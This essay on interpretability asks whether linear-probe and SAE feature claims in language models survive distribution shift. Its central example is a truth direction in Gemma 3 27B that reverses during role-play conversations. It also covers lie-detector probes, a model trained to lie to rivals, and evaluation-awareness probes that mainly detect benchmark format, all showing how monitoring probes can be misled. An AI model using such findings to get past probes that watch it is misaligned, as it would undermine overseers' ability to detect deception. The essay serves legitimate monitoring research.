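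Two other checks suit language models and need no labels. A researcher can recompute the faithfulness gap on each week's inputs. This could reveal gradual drift, but estimating a subspace takes many activations, so it can't flag a single text. For a single text, the researcher can put the same request in several formats and see whether the probe's decision changes. That would catch decisions close to the threshold, but a probe that makes the same mistake in every format would pass.

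## A worked case: factuality directions over a conversation

Inputs can shift within a single conversation, because the activation at each token depends on all the text before it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a few exchanges can reverse a direction that separates true answers from false ones. Researchers have proposed using such directions as lie detectors, which would have to work in long conversations as well as on isolated questions.

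### Finding the direction

Lampinen and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had another language model write yes/no questions and then reword each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which made "yes" and "no" equally common among the correct answers. If "yes" had been correct 80% of the time, a probe that only detected the word "yes" would have scored 80%.

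Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

The researchers presented each question twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them see how the network represents answers it wouldn't have given. They then fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was true, and kept 10% for testing. They chose a layer by comparing results on the held-out questions, including results from within the conversations they planned to study, which gave the direction a good chance of working there.

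They summarised the results with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −5. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change if a conversation lowers every score equally, which Lampinen and colleagues saw to some extent in one conversation, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold still works.

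### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the direction to questions with no conversation before them. They then tested it in a conversation where the user first announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for false answers. Two more exchanges follow, each with a question and a false answer. By the end of the third exchange, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed.

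The model's behaviour had changed too. It answered 99.0% of the general factual questions correctly with no conversation, but only 11.8% after the opposite-day exchange. The direction might therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

To rule this out, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by which answer was true. The refitted direction had to score true answers higher whether or not the model was supposed to give them. The remaining factuality results use this direction unless stated otherwise.

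### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues next used two longer conversations. One, which Murray Shanahan and Beth Singler had published earlier, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side, though it hadn't.

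In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
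| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because people disagree about the answers to questions about machine consciousness. It also lowered accuracy on identity questions, perhaps because the model had just claimed to be a god, so the line between generic and topic questions isn't sharp. The question sets may also be small. The consciousness percentages, for instance, would fit 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22.

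The reversal also appears when the direction is found in other ways. The original direction, fitted without opposite-day prompts, gave similar results. So did contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly with no conversation. After a conversation, these directions were usually at or below chance on questions about its topic, and often below chance even on generic questions.

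They also repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and the topic questions reversed again. A network computes the same activations for a given text whoever wrote it, so the repeat shows only that the result holds with different wording and that Gemma's own replies can lead it into the same state.

### An argument, a correction and two stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality scores swung back and forth as the model played one side and then the other.

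Lampinen and colleagues also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In this exchange, the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the true answers but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

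Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies it. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the scores. One about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed them more. False content alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the reversal, but this rests on only two stories, and neither retold the chakras conversation as fiction.

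### Layers, model sizes and steering

Choosing a deeper layer wouldn't fix the reversal in Gemma. The probe could reliably separate true from false answers only from about layer 24 to 26 onwards, and the reversal appeared at that point and lasted through the later layers. Some other truth probes fail only in early layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, these probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers.

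The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size is responsible or whether the smallest model makes less use of context. They reproduced the opposite-day reversals in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba. They couldn't test that model on the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation.

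The steering experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the right answer is "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no conversation, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

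Lampinen and colleagues measured the factuality direction only after the answer had been given, so their evidence about it covers only what a probe can detect and doesn't show that the direction affects the output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that general truth directions detect truth across many domains but steer less well than directions specific to one domain, which is another reason to test detection and steering separately.

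### The regime before and after

The table fills in the nine entries of the template for a feature claim. The middle column gives the entries a researcher could have written after testing the direction only on questions with no conversation. Lampinen and colleagues state no tolerance, so the table uses the weakest reasonable one.

| Entry | Before the findings | After the findings |
|---|---|---|
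| Network and version | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Unchanged |
| Layer and token position | A layer where truth is decodable; the answer token | Unchanged |
| Inputs | Yes/no questions with balanced answers | **The same questions with no conversation, or generic questions after conversations like those tested** |
| Scale of description | One direction, fitted with no conversation | **One direction, fitted with no conversation and on opposite day** |
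| Activation strength | Any | Unchanged |
| Intervention | None | Unchanged |
| Measured quantity | Margin over all questions | **Separate margins for generic and topic questions, at each turn** |
| Tolerated error | The margin must stay above zero | Unchanged |
| Expected failures | Ambiguous questions | **Questions on which the model has taken a false position earlier in the conversation** |

The right-hand column is a hypothesis based on a handful of conversations, so it needs testing on new ones.

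The most important change is that the inputs now include the preceding conversation. A turn number isn't enough to describe this change. In the argument about consciousness, the scores reverse when the speaker changes, so it would be false to call the direction "valid for the first five turns". The number of turns may also matter little in an ordinary conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. From turn 2 to turn 10, the probes still separated high from low states in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. The scores did drift, mostly between the first two turns.

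A useful entry would therefore state what instructions the earlier messages contain about how to answer, what positions the model has already taken, and whether the new question concerns the same topic. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context had a sizeable effect on a statement's score along such directions. Length and format can also matter. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe trained on three-line contexts that the researchers had reconstructed from their original scenarios was close to chance on complete conversations.

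The regime should also include the prompts used to find the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model is being evaluated, using 36 combinations of prompt wordings around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. The direction therefore depended heavily on the wording and hardly at all on which tasks were used.

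### What does the direction track?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play reading, on which the network's representations change to fit the role it is playing. Their best evidence is the argument, where the scores follow the side the model is taking. The partial recovery after the correction and the weak effect of the stories also fit this reading. The similar results with Gemma's own replies don't help to choose between readings, since any account based on the preceding text predicts them.

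Another possibility is that the direction never tracked factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations can't distinguish them.

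Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, a probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth (0.5 is chance). It had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which in those conversations is always the opposite of the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may be reading a retained copy of the true bit, which the prompt states. Still, the truth was recoverable from activations that the first probe ranked almost entirely in reverse.

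The first opposite-day result looks like the same mistake. Refitting on opposite-day prompts corrects it but leaves another ambiguity. One example is the question "Can unblocking a chakra cure an infection?"

| Situation | True answer | Answer the model is supposed to give | Answer its role treats as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

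The refitted direction's training data included only the first two situations. These are enough to distinguish the true answer from the one the model is supposed to give. But on opposite day the model is only pretending, and anyone playing the game understands that the real answer is still "No". So throughout the training data, the true answer is also the one a speaker in the model's role would believe. In the chakras conversation the two differ, and the direction matches what the speaker would believe. On generic questions that speaker would mostly be right, so the stable results there don't show that the direction tracks truth.

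The third reading is that the network's representation of what is true has moved. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) provide some support for this in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They define a truth vector as the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion, and they measured the angle between truth vectors with and without context in four models. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors further than context that agreed with it.

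Such a turn need not reverse a probe's output. If the probe's direction matches the original truth vector, turning that vector by an angle $\theta$ multiplies the margin by $\cos\theta$. A 60-degree turn halves the margin, and only a turn of more than 90 degrees makes it negative. Adarsh and colleagues also told the models to support or refute each statement, so their vectors may partly represent the position the model was told to take.

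A better test, which Lampinen and colleagues didn't run, would be to fit a new probe to topic questions from several role-play conversations, mixed with ordinary ones, with each answer labeled by whether it is actually true. If the probe worked on conversations it hadn't seen, the network would still represent the truth, and the old direction would have been the wrong place to look. If it failed, that would be some evidence of a deeper change, although the network might still represent the truth in a nonlinear form.

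For now, the best-supported view combines the first two readings. On this view, the refitted direction tracks what counts as true in the model's current role, which happens to match the facts in most conversations.

### Role-play in other models

No one seems to have repeated the long conversations on a model outside the Gemma family. The closest test complicates the role-play reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical characters. They used a truth probe to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as a claim about the ether for Charles Darwin. Under a system prompt, Llama adopted the character's identity in every test, but these statements stayed on the false side of the probe and scored only slightly higher than false statements the character would have rejected.

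Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest increase, 0.28, was for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

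So playing a role isn't always enough to reverse a truth direction. One difference is that in the chakras conversation the model had already made many claims about chakras, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompt only described a character. The reversal may require the model to have already made claims about the topic. Someone could test this by having the model argue for the ether over several turns before scoring the statement.

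*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers an alternative to the role-play account, treating examples in the context as evidence that updates a model's beliefs. In Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour changed along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering shifted the curve. Gradual updating fits the opposite-day result, in which the reversal grew over the turns. It fits the argument less well, because the scores changed direction with each speaker. A defender could say the belief is about which character is speaking, but then the account makes much the same predictions as role-play.

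### Methods that ignore time

Lampinen and colleagues draw on an earlier criticism of interpretability methods. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs ignore how language unfolds. An SAE's training loss adds up a separate sparsity penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ for each token $t$. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to assuming that

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

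Because each factor contains only one token's features, the features at one token carry no information about those at the next. Under this assumption, a French feature that is active on 1% of all tokens has a 1% chance of being active at the next token, even in the middle of a French letter. An SAE can still learn a feature that stays active for a whole letter, but nothing in the loss favours such a feature.

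Real activations are far from independent across tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, although 500 random vectors in a 2,304-dimensional space would account for about 22%. The activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text, while SAEs are designed on the assumption that the typical number of active features stays the same. A long conversation could therefore need more features at once than the SAE allows.

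Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. On web text it explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as the best standard SAE. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35–0.37 for SAE features.

This alone wouldn't fix the factuality direction. Lubana and colleagues drop the assumption that features at different tokens are independent, but still use one dictionary for the whole text. Lampinen and colleagues' results challenge a different assumption, that a direction keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. The slow part might still help researchers check whether a new conversation resembles the ones they tested a direction on, since a role that lasts twenty turns should show up there. A role that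 changes with every message, as in the argument about consciousness, might be harder to detect.

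## What to conclude when a feature claim fails under shift

Suppose a researcher claims that at least 95% of the tokens that activate an SAE direction in newspaper prose are French. Someone then runs the model on text messages and gets 60%. Text messages are outside the stated regime, so this result doesn't refute the claim as written. But some explanations of the failure would cast doubt on the claim even for newspapers.

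There are four main explanations:

- The network doesn't use the feature on text messages.
- The network uses the same variable (whether the text is French) but represents it along another direction.
- The label was wrong, and the direction tracked something that goes with French in newspapers, such as formal style.
- The measuring tool failed. The network still represents French along the same direction, but the probe or SAE misreads it.

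More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The new inputs may also contain less information about the feature. For example, the message "ok" is neither clearly French nor clearly English, so no probe could classify it by language.

In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the share of variance that a probe could predict fell after a shift in the data, from 0.64 to 0.40 for one quantity and from 0.64 to 0.34 for another. Either the representation had got worse or the new data carried less information. The models were trained on a statistical prediction task where the smallest possible error is known, which helps distinguish these explanations. Their error was within 3% of that minimum on the original data but more than twice the minimum on the new data, so harder data can't explain the whole decline in the models' own predictions.

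### Refitting and exchanging

The simplest test is to label some text messages and train a new probe on them. If no new probe works, the information is probably missing, though it could be present in a nonlinear form. If a new probe works, the researcher still has to find out whether the network uses what the probe detects.

For that, they can exchange activations between inputs. They take a base input and a source input, and copy the source's component along $v$ into the base:

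$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

If an English sentence's activation has a component of 0.5 along $v$ and a French sentence's has 6, exchanging the components adds $5.5v$ to the English activation. The model should then continue the English sentence in French. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

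*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses exchanges of internal variables to predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model must determine whether a price lies between two bounds, and the shifted version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers copy the relevant variable from a new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change to match the model's answer to the new prompt, they predict that this answer is correct. Across five tasks, this method raised the average AUROC by 13.84% compared with earlier methods.

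A researcher can also compare the size of a causal effect on the two kinds of text. Suppose adding one unit along $v$ raises the log-odds of a French continuation by 2 on newspaper prose but by only 0.05 on text messages. The network then barely uses $v$ on text messages.

A failed exchange is weak evidence unless the same exchange works on the original inputs. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers searched two versions of a model for a subspace that represents the carry in addition. Exchanges in the best subspace they found worked on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problem pairs. But they had worked on only 3.1% and 9.4% of the pairs used to select the subspace. The search may never have found the carry, so the result doesn't show that the models added without using a carry. A successful exchange can also mislead, because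 it may create an activation the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

### Has the variable gone or moved?

A researcher can conclude that the network doesn't use French on text messages only if exchanges fail along the old direction and along any direction that a new probe finds. No published case seems to establish this for a change of inputs alone.

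*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related case in which the network changes instead of the inputs. Under one training objective, freshly trained probes lost accuracy along with the old ones, so the information was gone. Under a different kind of continued training, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted to pairs of activations from before and after that training, restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information was still present but encoded differently.

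*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result for new inputs. Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct did badly on tasks they weren't trained on, especially when the answers were long. But linear probes did well on each dataset when trained on that dataset alone. The paper concludes that the information remains but its relation to the activations changes.

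This fits the explanation that the variable has moved, but it doesn't show that the probes detect the same variable. One probe might respond to familiar names in trivia questions and another to vague wording in summaries, and each would predict correctness on its own dataset. A stricter test is to exchange values between the two directions. For a French feature, the researcher reads the value along the new direction in a text message and writes it along the old direction in a newspaper sentence. If the model then continues the newspaper sentence in French, and the reverse exchange also works, both directions carry the same variable.

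An angle between the old and new directions isn't enough to show that anything has failed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this point about probes for harmful prompts that researchers took from one model and used on a second model trained from the first.

### When the label was wrong

Several groups have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary users' prompts, and treated the probes' accuracy as evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. Test prompts are usually multiple-choice questions or structured problems, while ordinary prompts are free text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's purpose from its format by collecting free-text test prompts and rewriting ordinary prompts in benchmark format. The table shows the share of each set that probes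 on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

| Probe trained on | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free text | Ordinary use, free text | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual contrast (first and third sets) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the four sets, the usual probe detects tests with 51% accuracy and benchmark format with 98% accuracy. Rewriting ordinary prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe responds to format rather than formality.

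The probe trained on all four sets did much better, but "test" may not be the right label for it either. The free-text tests all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may respond to that collection's style. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, which are certainly tests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found the same fault in probes for malicious prompts, which relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends comparing any new probe with a classifier that sees only the text, on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. The factuality direction that reversed during role-play is probably another example of this fault.

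### When the tool failed

The simplest failure of this kind is a misplaced threshold, as when a new format lowers every reading by the same amount. The researcher can check for this by refitting the constant $b$ while keeping the direction $w$ fixed.

A linear probe may also be too weak. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite estimates for a network with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. A search for the sparsest combination can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, but a linear readout needs about 20,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions therefore has enough for the search but far too few for the readout. In their artificial data the true directions never changed, so the failures of probes and SAEs on new combinations were due to the tools.

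Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers need other evidence. The best evidence would be that swapping values along the original direction still has its usual effect on text messages and that a different tool can detect French in them.

The table summarises the tests and says what happens to the original claim if the failure was outside its regime.

| Explanation | Refitting on the new inputs | Exchange on the new inputs | Original claim |
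|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | Fails, or finds something without causal effects | Fails along old and new directions | Survives |
| Another direction | Works | Fails along the old direction, works along the new one | Survives, but the new direction needs its own claim, as a realigned dictionary does |
| Wrong label | May work | Along the old direction, changes the correlate or nothing | The measured percentage survives, but the label was wrong from the start |
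| Failed tool | Works, perhaps with only a new threshold or a better method | Works along the old direction | Survives as a claim about the network, but the tool needs its own limits |

If the failure was inside the regime and exceeded the tolerance, the claim as written is false whatever the explanation.

### Saving any claim by narrowing it

The original claim survives in most of these cases because the failure was outside its regime. The strongest objection to regime-bound realism is that an author can always save a failed claim by narrowing its regime. Cordero's *Models and representation in functional realism* reports a similar complaint about realists who believe only selected parts of a theory, that their criteria for selecting those parts allow regrettable choices.

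One way to make a feature claim hold is to choose inputs that fit it. Suppose we have 10,000 sentences, half of them French, and a random direction with a threshold that splits them in half. It will classify about 5,000 correctly. If we remove the sentences it misclassifies, the random direction is a perfect "French feature" on those that remain.

Another way is to choose the direction. A probe on $d$-dimensional activations has $d$ weights and one constant, so it has $d + 1$ adjustable numbers. To give $d + 1$ sentences any labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it has to satisfy

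$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d + 1.$$

These $d + 1$ linear equations in $d + 1$ unknowns have a solution whatever the labels are, provided the points don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than $d$ dimensions. With $d = 4{,}096$, a researcher can toss a coin for each of 4,097 sentences and find a direction that perfectly "represents" the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single SAE feature can separate one set of inputs from the rest exactly when the smallest convex regions containing the two sets don't touch. Every way of dividing those 4,097 points in two meets this condition.

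### Which replies work

A researcher who fixes the regime in advance can't delete failures, but can still fit the direction to the regime. They could announce the 4,097 sentences first and then train the probe on them.

Held-out inputs can reveal whether a probe has only fitted chance patterns in its training data. A least-squares probe trained to predict coin tosses assigned to 10,000 sentences would match about 80% of those tosses, but only about 50% of the tosses for new sentences. The chance of matching at least 95% of 200 new tosses is less than one in $10^{43}$. However, held-out newspaper sentences can't expose a wrong label, because they contain the same correlations as the training sentences. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can score highly whether the network has learned the variable as an axis or the variable is merely decodable.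 It proposes three diagnostics for telling these apart, one of which is success on new distributions.

Control labels show how well a method does when there is nothing to find. Noël adapts a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, and finds that directions built to contain no information about evaluation still recover much of each published score for evaluation awareness. Controls are especially important for SAEs because a large dictionary offers many opportunities for a match by chance. If each of 16,000 directions has a 50% chance of being active on each of 20 texts, about 20 directions will agree with any given labelling on at least 17 texts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that larger dictionaries inflated scores in this way. The choice of score also matters, since dictionaries of frozen random directions do well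 on some scores. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), tests of whether a few features can control a specific task do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones.

A useful regime covers more than the cases where the claim has already succeeded. "Newspaper prose from 2025" is a short description that covers millions of untested sentences. The regime used to defend the random direction can only be described by listing its 5,000 sentences, so we can't use it to predict what will happen on any others.

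*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) constructs regimes after the fact. It runs exchanges between every pair of inputs, links two inputs if the exchange works both ways, and looks for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked to each other. Some groups will appear by luck. If each exchange had a 50% chance of working, two inputs would be linked a quarter of the time, and 1,000 inputs would contain several hundred fully linked groups of eight but probably none of ten. So a group of eight would be unsurprising, but a group of 300 would need an explanation. Even then, the researcher should describe what the 300 have in common and test the description on new inputs.

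A correct forecast of where failure begins is stronger evidence, because a false claim is unlikely to produce one. If a feature works on four of eight kinds of text, someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of naming the right four. Huang and colleagues come closest to making such a forecast, but they predict a model's mistakes rather than the failures of a feature claim.

An explanation of why a feature claim fails outside its regime adds something only if it predicts what will happen on other inputs. "The probe detects benchmark format" predicts that reformatting an ordinary prompt will fool the probe and that giving it a formal tone won't, and Devbunova found both. By contrast, "text messages are too different" would fit any failure on text messages and predicts nothing about emails.

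None of these replies is enough alone, but together they answer the objection. A claim can satisfy all of them only if it predicts results that its author couldn't have chosen. The objection still applies to any claim whose author narrowed the regime after a failure and hasn't yet tested the narrowed claim.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1946 that evidence always supports rival generalisations equally well. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version of his example in which something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green.

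Labels for directions have similar rivals. For example, a text is "news-French" if it is French and from a newspaper, or English and from anywhere else. No test on newspaper prose can distinguish "French" from "news-French". The claim "this direction tracks French in newspaper prose" isn't like grue, because it makes no prediction about other texts. But an author who relabels the direction "French in newspapers, slang in text messages" after seeing it fail has invented a label very like grue.

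Aaronson and colleagues prefer "green" because it depends on fewer features. They prove that rules of this kind carry over to new distributions under certain conditions. Suppose each input has $n$ features (here, any properties listed for an input), and the true rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of them. Let $h$ be any rule that also uses at most $k$ and fits all $m$ training examples. If

$$m \geq C\,\frac{D + k \log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

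then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every such $h$ is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs from any new distribution in which the features used by $f$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution as before. All the other features may change completely. $C$ is a constant, and $D$ is the VC-dimension of rules on $k$ features, the largest number of points for which such rules can fit every possible labelling.

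The proof starts from a standard result that this many examples is enough to make $f$ and $h$ disagree on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original distribution. Whether they disagree on a particular input depends only on features that $f$ or $h$ uses. If the shift doesn't change the distribution of those features, $f$ and $h$ disagree exactly as often as before.

The condition has to cover the features that $h$ uses as well as those that $f$ uses. Suppose the true answer is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule "$x_1$, but reversed when $x_2 = 1$" fits every training example. If $x_2$ is always 1 in the new data, this rule is always wrong. Grue is such a rule, with the date as $x_2$. It uses two features (the kind of stone and the date), while green uses one, so a learner restricted to one feature can't choose grue.

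Goodman's answer to appeals to simplicity was that people whose language had basic words for "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would find our "green" more complicated, because they would have to mention a date to define it. The theorem takes the list of features as given, so it doesn't refute him. Directions in a network raise the same difficulty, since the directions for French and formality can be replaced by their sum and difference.

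Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, in which $f$ and $h$ each depend on a low-dimensional subspace. This version requires more data. A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions has a VC-dimension of 4,097, as in the narrowing objection. If the researcher instead picks one of 16,000 SAE directions and a threshold, the VC-dimension is at most $4 \times 2 + 10 \ln 16{,}000$, or about 105, by a bound from the same paper. The number of examples needed is proportional to this dimension, so on these bounds a claim about an SAE direction needs about a fortieth as many. This reduction holds only if the dictionary was learned without the labels and a single direction in it determines the property.

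Under the theorem, subject matter, date and publisher can all vary within a regime as long as the things that $f$ and $h$ depend on keep the same joint distribution. But nobody can list everything that determines whether a text is French, so nobody can check this condition for text messages in advance.

An experiment by Aaronson and colleagues also leaves the theorem's condition unverified. They trained models on California census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then tested them on Texas. Accuracy in Texas was 86.8% with about 100 of the 711 available columns and 77.3% with about 700, although accuracy on new Californians hardly changed. This shows an association between sparsity and transfer, but they note that they measured how much single columns shifted, not joint distributions, and didn't observe which features the true rule uses.

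### Is this still realism?

An instrumentalist can accept all these tests, because held-out accuracy, successful exchanges and correct forecasts are all successes in prediction or control. Effective realists call a feature real only where these successes occur, so the word "real" seems to add nothing. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters work towards measurable goals and don't insist on explaining behaviour through a model's internals. They can refit a probe when it fails without asking whether the variable moved or was never there. *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology*, though sympathetic to effective realism, says that existing accounts have trouble making explicit in what way they are realist. A realist who makes truth relative to scale concedes even more to the instrumentalist.

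The best realist answer is that a feature claim is about causes. Suppose a classifier that counts words identifies French as accurately as a direction in the network does. Only the direction is part of what makes the model write in French. Now suppose a corpus contains only formal French and casual English, so that a formality direction also predicts French perfectly. An effective realist would say that labeling this direction "French" is wrong even within this corpus, because swapping values along it between texts would change the style and not the language. Someone who cares only about predicting labels would have no reason to object until the corpus changed.

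Philosophers of physics have made similar arguments. *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology* bases effective realism on modal structure, meaning facts about what would happen under different conditions. Yan argues in *Renormalization Group Realism and Causal Realism* that the renormalization group involves causal relations that anti-realists can't capture. Yan's target is constructive empiricism, the view that we should believe only what a theory implies about observable things. That view is less relevant to networks, where researchers can record every activation. They disagree instead about whether the division into features belongs to the network or only to the description.

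An instrumentalist can reply that the results of interventions, including untried ones, are among the things to predict. They can also expect new methods to agree because earlier ones did. They would then reject the same label as the realist in the formality example and share nearly all of the realist's expectations. The two would still disagree about explanation. The realist says independent methods agree because they detect the same part of the computation, while the instrumentalist accepts the agreement and declines to explain it.

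Regime-bound realism differs from an instrumentalism limited to a feature's usefulness for the task at hand, but in practice it differs very little from one that covers every possible intervention and method. That seems acceptable for the realist, since the second kind of instrumentalist has accepted almost all of the content of a feature claim about the network.

### Can tested shifts stand for untested ones?

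If a feature survives ten kinds of shift chosen at random from all those it will encounter, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would survive at least 74% of the full set, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. But researchers usually test the shifts they think of or have datasets for, and these aren't a random sample.

Transfer between related datasets varies a lot. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested a method that makes probes easier to reuse. The method averaged an AUROC of 87.0 (out of 100) between trivia datasets and 75.3 from one mathematics dataset to another. Between two datasets of harmful content, it averaged 77.9, slightly below an ordinary probe, and the paper describes transfer there as not uniformly reliable.

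Shifts can also combine. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence did. This held in all six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. When they made two changes at once, it held in five of the six.

This resembles Ruetsche's worry that physicists survey only the theories they can already describe. *Challenges to Effective Realism* replies to her partly by using first-order scientific evidence to defend the range of theories considered. For a network in use, the corresponding evidence is a record of the inputs it receives. A random sample of last month's inputs can represent the rest of that month's inputs, and next month's too if people keep using the system in the same way. For inputs unlike any in the record, a researcher has to rely on an explanation of what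 the feature depends on. How much they should trust that explanation depends on how many earlier failures it predicted correctly.
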